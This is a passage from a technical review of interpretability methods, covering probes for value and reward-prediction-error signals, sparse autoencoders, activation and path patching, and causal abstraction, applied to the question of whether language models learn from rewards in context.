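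Probes also need a baseline that doesn't use the activations. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) found that a probe on the prompt alone recovered the benchmark label nearly as well as one on the model's hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether two Qwen3 models would solve hard mathematics problems. A probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for saying that it used information in the hidden states.

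The same study shows how much a probe's training affects its readings. Some wrong solutions contain a fatal step, after which almost no continuation reaches the right answer, while others could have been rescued at any point. For the larger model, the first probe gave a random solution with a fatal step a higher final score than a random rescuable one 76% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same activations but with different labels and a different procedure, did so only 40% of the time. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the solution's length. This is partly because the researchers defined that step using the chances of success at later points, which the model has not yet reached.

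### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou used probes to look for both value and error in models solving mathematics problems and other tasks with a checkable answer. The reward r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the value of a partly written solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the residual stream.

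Their value probe V is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It reads the activation at one layer and outputs a number. Training minimises the sum of squared TD errors over the whole response, where

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

while the model is writing, and δ = r − V(s_T) at the end. Here sₜ is the problem plus the first t tokens of the response, s_T is the finished response, and γ is 0.99999. The TD learning takes place in the training of the probe. It would work equally well on activations from a language model that computes no TD errors.

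Minimising this loss as written also smooths the value curve. Suppose a solution depends on one step that goes right half the time, and the response ends soon afterwards. The correct value is 0.5 before the step and either 1 or 0 after it, but with γ close to 1, minimising the squared differences gives 0.5 before and 0.75 or 0.25 after. Standard TD learning avoids this by adjusting only the earlier value in each difference.

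Xu and colleagues tested how many coordinates the probe needs by adding up the sizes of the weights leaving each input coordinate and removing the coordinates with the smallest totals. They measured how well the probe's output predicted success at the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything. The AUC hardly fell even when less than 1% of the coordinates remained. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which has 3,584 coordinates, 1% is about 36. The researchers call the remaining coordinates value neurons, and found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models and on coding and instruction-following tasks.

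The predictions were modest, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all the coordinates and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. Predicting from the length of the question reached 0.62 and did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks for the smallest model. The researchers also used the best pruning level in each case, which tends to favour their method. At the end of a response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

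That increase suggests that the activations gain information about success as the model writes, but other results are less clear. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict success from the first few tokens of reasoning, and that the signal then stayed stable when problem difficulty was controlled for. The paper concludes that models track their own progress, but a signal that did so should become more accurate as the solution takes shape. A stable signal could instead reflect an estimate formed at the start.

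### What zeroing the value neurons removed

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that normally solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. They compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of coordinates chosen in four other ways: at random, by a probe for the next token, and by two methods for shrinking networks, weight magnitude and Wanda.

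| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Weight magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The model depends on these coordinates. The next-token probe is the most useful control because the same selection procedure, run with a different target, selected almost entirely different coordinates.

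But a model that solves 1.2% of the problems has probably lost something more basic than a value estimate. A student who can't judge whether a solution is going well can still do arithmetic, so losing that judgment doesn't obviously explain this much damage.

The researchers tested for general damage with questions that only require recalling a fact. After they zeroed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. On three reasoning benchmarks, accuracy fell by 16 to 40 points. This suggests the damage is selective, but reasoning also takes many more tokens than naming a fact. Suppose zeroing the neurons adds a 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake at every token. A 5-token answer would then avoid such mistakes 98.5% of the time, but a 300-token solution would avoid them only 41% of the time. Damage unrelated to reward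 could therefore look specific to reasoning. The researchers also did not run the recall test on layer 5, where the effect on mathematics was largest. Long tasks that require no judgement of success, such as copying a list, would make a better comparison.

Xu and colleagues themselves raise a second concern, that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. Such coordinates affect everything the model does, because each layer begins by dividing the residual stream by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size. If one coordinate is 100 and the other 3,583 are about 1, the root mean square is 1.95. Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces it to about 1, which nearly doubles every other input to the layer. A probe could also rely on a large coordinate simply because small changes in it are easy to use.

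As controls, the researchers zeroed four kinds of coordinates that earlier work had linked to extreme activations or weights. In layer 2, zeroing three of these kinds left accuracy on MATH500 between 73% and 76%, and zeroing the fourth, called rogue dimensions, lowered it to 65.8%. Zeroing the value neurons lowered it to 37.0%, so well-known outliers don't explain the whole effect in that layer. But the researchers report these controls only for layer 2, and they still list large activations as a possible confound.

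A stricter control would match each value neuron with other coordinates of similar activation strength in the same layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this for SAE features, pairing each one with five random features of similar strength at the same positions. Removing the features of interest did more damage than removing their controls, even among the least active quarter, so strength alone could not explain the difference. Replacing each coordinate with its value from another problem would also be less disruptive than setting it to zero, which can produce activations that never normally occur in the model. However, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing with two alternatives and found the same overall pattern with all three.

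The positions of the value neurons are fairly stable. The sets found in the original Qwen model and in a version trained further by reinforcement learning had an overlap of 0.283 (shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set). Each set has 36 coordinates, so about 16 are shared, while chance would give less than one. The model therefore had many of these coordinates before it was trained to reason for rewards. Coordinates with large activations would probably also stay in the same places, so this result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not give its results.

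### Dopamine neurons

For errors, Xu and colleagues needed a label at each step of a solution. They divided every response into paragraphs and, at each paragraph break, had the model complete the solution several times. The share of correct completions is an estimate V̂ of the value at that point, and the error for paragraph t is

δₜ = γV̂(sₜ) − V̂(sₜ₋₁)

If 3 of 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the error is about +0.5. The researchers trained a smaller probe to predict these errors from the average activation over the paragraph. They trained and tested it only on errors larger than 0.3 in either direction.

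Counting completions gives a noisy estimate of a value. With 8 completions at each break and a true success rate of 50% throughout, about 21% of paragraphs would pass the threshold by chance. The researchers also rescaled each coordinate by its mean and spread over the whole response, so the rescaled activation at an early paragraph depends partly on text the model has not yet written.

The probe's correlation with the errors again stayed nearly flat as the researchers removed coordinates, so a few coordinates did about as well as the full set. The researchers call the remaining coordinates dopamine neurons. But the correlation was weak even with the full set. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across layers, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance in the ranks. It was lower at every other threshold they tried, and only 0.15 when they included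 errors down to 0.1.

The clearest examples come from coordinate 1517 in layer 5. In the examples shown, its activation peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a larger Qwen model moved these peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% did not. This is consistent with an error computed from values, but any lesion that disrupts the model's reasoning should also change when the model appears to make progress.

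The probe was more useful for choosing between solutions. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates and continued with the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when picking a candidate at random and 67.3% when asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%. The researchers used the probe's best layer, so the gain on MATH500 may be larger than it would be on new problems. Still, the activations contain information about a step's quality that the model doesn't fully use when it writes on its own.

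### Tracking progress without learning

The values in this study are the model's chances of reaching the right answer from its current point in the text. They can change a lot without the model learning anything. For example, a chess program with a fixed evaluation function rates its position higher after the opponent blunders. The difference between the two ratings has the form of a TD error, but the program will rate both positions the same in the next game.

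In TD learning, the error changes the value of the earlier state, and the new value affects the learner's choice the next time it reaches that state. A mathematics solution never returns to a state, since each partial solution occurs only once. A dopamine neuron could therefore track progress well without influencing any stored estimate. The TD-like SAE features that Demircan and colleagues reported in Llama are more relevant to learning, because the model in their task returned to the same choices after receiving rewards.

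A researcher could use the probes of Xu and colleagues to test directly whether TD errors revise a model's value estimate. The researcher would give the model a series of similar problems in one prompt, tell it after each whether its answer was right, and use the probe to read the value at the start of each problem. If the value was high but the answer was wrong, an estimate revised by TD errors should start lower on the next problem of the same kind, by an amount proportional to the gap between the predicted value and the outcome. To rule out a general response to negative feedback, the researcher would also check that the value changes less on an unrelated problem. A fixed evaluation of each solution would not produce this pattern.

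### Sparse features or supervised probes

When the target is known, a probe should usually beat a dictionary. An SAE writes an activation as x = Dz + c + e, where e is the reconstruction error. The reading of a linear probe is then

w·x = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c + w·e

A probe on the features z can reproduce the first two terms, but it can't recover whatever part of the variable lies in e and is absent from z. A probe limited to a few features loses more. However, the features might make the right answer easier to find when there are few labelled examples or the labels are unreliable.

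Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five standard methods on the raw activations across 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained the SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, and then measured it on new data. With plenty of examples, they chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no average improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes, and did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the researchers corrupted the labels.

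The comparison also showed that a weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of SAE probes. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of the tasks. When the researchers gave the SAE probes each feature's highest activation over the whole text, that figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When a baseline also used the whole text, through a simple attention mechanism, the figure fell to 8.7%.

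The features also failed to generalize to new kinds of text. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. A feature that tracks value in a game about fruit might similarly fail when the same game is about doors and keys.

Newer dictionaries have not improved probing results much. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a method that learns features more consistent between training runs, but the method's scores on the same 113 tasks are close to those of the best SAEs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports no gain from a new training objective when probes could use up to five features. The pattern also appears outside language models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while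 no single SAE feature passed the tests for that task.

The one partial exception is work by Subhnil and colleagues, who also tried to separate problems that were beyond the model from those where a single step ruined the solution. The same classifier did better on sparse transcoder features than on the hidden states. They suspect that part of the gap is due to the number of features, which is 40 to 64 times the width of the hidden states, but they did not test a random encoding of the same width.

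Dictionaries have an advantage over probes when nobody has identified the variable, because a probe can't be trained for a concept that nobody has thought of. *Position* (2025) argues that most negative results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts, and that the positive ones come from discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes readers click on a headline.

A search for a learning algorithm falls between the two cases, because the variable is known only if the proposed algorithm is right. If a model uses some other method whose numbers resemble Q-values, a probe trained on Q-values will still output numbers close to them. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a useful parallel, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, in which a panel of language models judged about a quarter of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical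 text was more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. Those labels were used to select the feature but not to learn it.

For the points game, it therefore makes sense to start by using a dictionary to look for quantities that the textbook algorithms leave out, such as the marks that small transformers put on their memories of a maze. Each candidate then needs its own probe and a test on records where the candidates differ. For example, a learner that uses counts reaches the same estimate after rewards of 1, 1, 0 as after 0, 1, 1, but a learner with a fixed step size reaches different estimates. A probe trained on counts and a probe trained on the fixed-step values would each tend to reproduce its own labels, so it is better to compare how well they predict the model's choices on records that neither probe was trained on.

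## Tracing the path from new evidence to a changed answer

A probe can show that an estimate is readable from a model's activations, but testing whether the model uses the estimate requires changing those activations. Causal tracing does this without a dictionary. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one piece of evidence, copies activations from one run into the other, and checks which copies change the answer.

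### Two prompts that differ in one reward

The basic method is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the model runs once normally on a source prompt and once on a target prompt, then runs on the target prompt again with an activation from the source run patched in.

Suppose record A gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 for an action, record B gives 0, 1, 0, and every other word is the same. The prompt then asks how likely the action is to pay next time. A model that predicts like a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior answers 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B. In the third run, the model reads A, but at one token and layer the researcher replaces the residual stream with the vector from the same place in the B run. The size of the effect is

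effect = (patched answer − answer to A) / (answer to B − answer to A)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete switch to B's answer.

Patching can start at the first reward, the only word that differs between the prompts. At the bottom of the network, patching this token is equivalent to changing the word, so the effect is 1 whatever the algorithm. The effect falls to 0 in higher layers, after attention has copied the needed information to later tokens. At the final token, the effect is 0 at the bottom, and it is 1 at the top because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. A complete switch in the last layers therefore doesn't help identify the algorithm. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues moved the final token's activation between grid and ring walks in Llama 3.1 8B, the effect rose from 0.60 at layer 16 to 0.99 at layer 30.

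The layers in between are more useful. If the effect at the first reward ends around layer 40 and the effect at the final token begins there, information probably moves directly from the reward to the final token, as it would in a counting model. If the effect at the first reward ends at layer 15 and the effect at the final token begins at layer 40, the information is probably held at other tokens in between. If the model revises its estimate after each reward, the effect should move to the second reward and then the third in successively deeper layers.

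The third reward is a good place to look for a stored estimate, because the word there is 0 in both records. The answer after a swap depends on what later tokens read from it:

| What later tokens read at the third reward | Value in A | Value in B | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The revised estimate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The error, which they apply to the earlier estimate of 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.65 |

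In the last row, the model computes 0.75 − 0.5/5 = 0.65. This would be the most informative result, because the answer moves away from B's and matches neither record. An answer of 0.4 would show that the token carries a summary of the past, but not whether the summary is a mean or a pair of counts.

### Following one connection

Activation patching shows that an activation at some place in the model affects the answer, but not which route the information takes from there. Path patching tests a single connection between a sender and a receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on A with the sender's activation taken from B and all other attention heads held at their A values, and saves the receiver's resulting activation. The researcher then runs the model on A again, replacing only the receiver's activation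 with the saved one. Any change in the answer must come from the sender's effect on the receiver that didn't pass through another head.

In the reward example, the sender could be a head that writes to the third reward token, and the receiver could be a head at the final token. If patching only this path has much less effect than patching the sender along all paths, most of the information goes through other heads, perhaps at tokens such as "Episode is over".

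Even simple facts can reach the answer through intermediate tokens. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model is told that a dog is called Pepper and then asked for the dog's name. Patching the name's token switched the answer completely until the late layers. But blocking the answer from attending to that token removed only 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the block covered layers 23 to 27. The rest of the benefit came through other tokens.

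### Matching a model to an algorithm

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching, but the term also covers a stricter test in which researchers make the same swap in a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm stores an estimate after two rewards, which is 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B. Putting 0.5 into the algorithm's run on A changes its answer to 0.4. The researcher then replaces the model's activations thought to hold this estimate in A with those from B, and checks whether the model also answers 0.4. The share of cases in which the model and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If every allowed intervention has matching effects in both, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

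Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* to study how models follow what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They studied Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, and ran each test on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly.

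In one test with Llama 3 70B, the answer to the original story was "coffee". A second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The test patched the final token's vector from the second story into the model's run on the original. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. At that stage, the vector apparently holds a pointer to the first drink rather than the drink itself, and the model follows the pointer within the original story.

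In this mechanism, called a lookback, the model stores an order-of-mention label at the drink's token, forms a matching label at the question, and uses attention to fetch the drink. A model that learned from rewards in this way might look up a useful earlier episode and copy its action, without revising any value estimate. Swapping activations in the middle layers would then make it copy the action from a different episode in the same record.

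They also tested a sentence saying whether one character can see the other, which changes what a character knows. Patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23, using a story where the character can see, changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. The researchers explain this as a match between two labels, which fails if only one changes. A failed patch at a single token is therefore weak evidence that the token has no role. The stories follow a fixed template, so other texts may involve other mechanisms, but the "beer" result is hard to explain without some kind of pointer.

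Models may also leave a stored state unchanged when objects move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts that list the contents of boxes and then add or remove objects. Erasing a "removed" signal at the object's token made the model list the object again, while erasing the corresponding signal at the box's token did not. The model seems to mark the object as gone instead of updating a stored list of the box's contents.

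### Four ways to track a changing state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) ran a more mathematical test in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained models, mostly a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. The final order depends on the sequence of rearrangements, so a model can't simply count them.

The two inputs in each pair differed only in the first rearrangement. The researchers ran the altered input and restored the original activations for every token up to some position, one layer at a time. They scored the result as in the reward example, using the difference in log-probability between the two answers. Before the experiment, they worked out what four algorithms would produce:

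| Algorithm | How it works | Expected result of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Adds one rearrangement per layer | The stretch that must be restored grows by one token per layer |
| Parallel | Handles the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers | Restoring earlier tokens stops working everywhere after the same layer |
| Associative | Combines neighbours, then pairs, then groups of four | The stretch that must be restored doubles with each layer |
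| Parity-associative | First finds whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then combines as above | As for associative, but with a region where the answer is only half restored |

Each trained model matched one of the last two patterns, and probes supported the same division. The researchers found no evidence for the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. For 100 rearrangements, doubling needs only seven layers, while the sequential method needs about 100. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms, and the associative type generally performed better on longer sequences.

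An associative learner could follow an update rule exactly without storing the intermediate estimates. With a fixed step of 1/3, a reward of 1 turns an estimate v into (2/3)v + 1/3, and a reward of 0 turns it into (2/3)v. A reward of 1 followed by a reward of 0 therefore turns v into (4/9)v + 2/9. The model could store this combined rule at a token, as the numbers 4/9 and 2/9, before it has worked out v, so a search for estimates at that token would find none.

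Li, Guo and Andreas warn that the expected patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm. The method also depends on having the right candidate algorithms. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, and without it, many of their models would have matched none of the other three.

### Evidence that models reread the prompt

A coin-flip study comes close to the reward example. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models records of tosses and distinguished the content of a belief, meaning the current prediction, from its weight, meaning how many new tosses it is worth. To measure the weight, they added m new tosses and estimated how strongly the new prediction depended on the old record (a) and on the new tosses (S):

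w = m · a/S

If a is 0.75 and S is 0.25 after 16 new tosses, the old belief carries as much weight as 48 tosses, so w is 48. For an ideal observer, w equals the number of tosses in the record.

The researchers then copied the activations at the end of a 64-toss record into the end of an 8-toss record. If the last tokens held a running estimate, the short record's prediction should have moved most of the way to the long record's, but it moved at most 14% of the way. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record's weight stayed at about 2 tosses, the same as after a sham copy, while the long record's weight was 21.

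Another test hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the positions after them, but kept the activations at the last 16 tosses as they had been computed from the full record. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 34% of the belief's content and 29% of its weight. It should have kept much more if those activations had carried a running total.

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of the evidence and recover the weight of a belief by rereading the text. Steering gave a similar result in the two 8-billion-parameter models. A vector added once to the activations could change the prediction, but its effect faded faster than that of natural records. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for natural records. In Qwen3.8-27B, the added belief lasted about as well as a natural one. Three-quarters of that model's layers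 carry a recurrent state from token to token, which could explain the difference, but the researchers had no comparable model without such layers to test this.

These results are evidence against a learner that keeps a single running estimate. They don't rule out a summary spread over many tokens, because the copy covered only the end of the record. The task also had no actions or rewards to learn from.

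Other patching studies from 2026 show that context can change an internal variable the model uses. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* injected a different belief about a user's preferences into a fine-tuned model. The model's flight recommendation tended to change to match the injected belief, while a random vector barely affected it. The effect peaked around layers 15 to 22 and fell to chance in the upper layers, even though probes could still read the belief there.

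*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copied the outputs of selected attention heads from prompts with ten examples of an abstract pattern into prompts with one. This patch raised accuracy on the pattern ABA from 17% to 88%, compared with 99% for ten real examples. The paper argues that a patch carrying just the answer would have reached 99%, so this patch must carry some of the rule. But a patch carrying an incomplete copy of the answer would also fall short of 99%. Researchers could settle this by applying the patch before the model sees the question, when there is no answer to copy.

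### Activations the model would never produce

Patching assumes that the altered state is one the model could plausibly be in. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this assumption fails. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Copying a whole vector avoids this at the patched token, but later layers may still receive a combination of activations across tokens that no prompt produces. The researchers found unnatural activations with several common methods, including SAE reconstructions.

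Such activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but they can also trigger a pathway the model never normally uses, and so produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test set, so the researchers knew exactly which of their 1.4 million interventions depended on the planted pathways.

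On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how far a patched activation lay from its natural neighbours was worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. A better test limited later neurons to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then checked how much of the decision survived. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural.

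In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% for one search on a grammar task, but that search excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Simple patches are probably safer than interventions optimised to give the desired answer.

### Later layers that compensate

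Removing one part of a model can change what other parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was removed, another often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributed some self-repair of this kind to normalisation, whose rescaling could make up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average. Removing a component that carries a real error signal can therefore make the signal look unimportant.

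Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage at all. They studied true/false judgements in four models. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the judgement. Instead of deleting this signal, they set it to a series of strengths λ, from +1 (its normal value) through 0 to −1 (its value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later neuron to the judgement was close to

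E = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants. If γ is negative, the neuron opposes the signal all the time, and deleting the signal merely removes the opposition. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

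Most of this evidence comes from directions that the researchers chose for their links to words about truth. In a second task, with GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same equation, and all seven opposed the signal. The method suits learning variables well because an update rule specifies exactly how much an estimate should change with the error, and a deletion can't measure that slope.

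### Can any network match any algorithm?

The match between a model and an algorithm also depends on how the researcher maps the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. A variable rarely corresponds to a fixed set of neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map φ that transforms the activation into separate parts. They swap one part between two runs and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. In distributed alignment search, a common version of this method, φ is usually a rotation, trained so that the model's answers after the swap agree with the algorithm's.

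Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the input, and that for any required output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complex φ can then work out the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variable, and produce an activation that gives the right answer, so φ itself performs the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

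The problem also appeared in practice. The researchers trained complex maps on Pythia models for a task that asks who received an object in a sentence. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a rotation instead, accuracy came close to 100% only once the model had finished training. The proof guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs or that training will find it. On another task, all the maps stayed near 50% for one algorithm, probably because even the most complex one was too small.

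Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments in philosophy that almost any physical system implements any computation if the definitions are loose enough. They respond by distinguishing implementation from good explanation. A contrived map may give complete control over the cases it covers, but a useful explanation should also predict what the model does in new ones. Linear maps are attractive partly because they seem closer to how networks store information, although the researchers expect some systems to need other kinds.

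A similar dispute concerns narrower maps. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping even a linear part of an activation can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, and called this an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that their definition also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions.

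Prediction on new cases is the more practical standard in a search for learning algorithms. A complex map could make a model that counts rewards look like one that computes errors. To prevent this, the researcher should use some records to fix one direction and one scale for the error, then apply both unchanged to records with different names, rewards and lengths.

### Testing a candidate error feature

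A researcher can get that direction from a dictionary and test it by patching. Suppose a model has learned to predict the rewards in records like A and B, and its answers closely match the Bayesian mean. If the answers follow a different rule instead, the researcher should fit that rule first and use it for all the predictions below.

The researcher trains an SAE on activations from every token between a reward and the next choice. Then, in one set of records, the researcher compares cases with the same latest reward and looks for a feature that changes with earlier rewards as an error should. Suppose one feature's activation is 5 + 4δ, where δ is the error. At the third reward, it is 2 in record A, where the error is −0.75, and 3 in record B, where the error is −0.5.

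The test is to run A and raise the feature from 2 to 3 at that token. The researcher adds one unit of the feature's direction to the residual stream and leaves everything else in the vector alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This should change the error by +0.25 and the next estimate by a fifth of that, from 0.6 to 0.65. The record then continues with more rewards, the same in the patched and unpatched runs. The difference between the two runs should shrink at a rate that depends on the algorithm:

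| Procedure | Immediately | After 1 more reward | After 2 more | After 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-driven, with a step that shrinks as in the Bayesian mean | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Error-driven, with a fixed step of 1/5 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Recounts the rewards in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No learning role, but pushes every later answer upward | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

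These differences are small, so the researcher would need to average over many records. Changing the error by −0.25 should have the opposite effect, and several changes in between should give a straight line with a slope of 1/5. A shallower line could mean that later layers partly cancel the change, or that the model also draws on the prompt again. Every change should keep the feature within its natural range. Setting a feature to zero, as in the Llama study, may not do this.

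A counting model could still produce the first row of the table if it treated the change as a slightly larger reward, because adding 0.25 to the reward has the same effect on the mean as adding 0.25 to the error. A second experiment distinguishes a counting model from one that learns only through the error feature. The researcher changes the third reward in the text from 0 to 1 but holds the error feature at 2, its value for the original reward. A model that learns only through this feature should still answer 0.6, while a counting model should answer 0.8 because it uses the new reward in the text.

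If the dictionary also has a feature for the estimate, changing the error should change that feature at later tokens. Holding the feature at its original value should then cancel the effect on the answer. If the answer still changes, the error affects it by another route.

Several controls would make a positive result more convincing:

- Changes of the same size along other features that are about equally active, including ones that track the latest reward and the position in the record, should not produce the predicted pattern.
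- Changing the error for one action should leave the model's estimate for an unrelated action alone.
- The answer should survive when the researcher limits later neurons to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did.
- The whole procedure should succeed on a small transformer built to learn from errors and fail on one built to count.

A failed test in the large model would not rule out error-driven learning. The error could be spread over several features, which researchers would then have to change together. It could also exist only as an attention score, as in the SARSA layer. Researchers could then run the same test by adding a known amount to that score.
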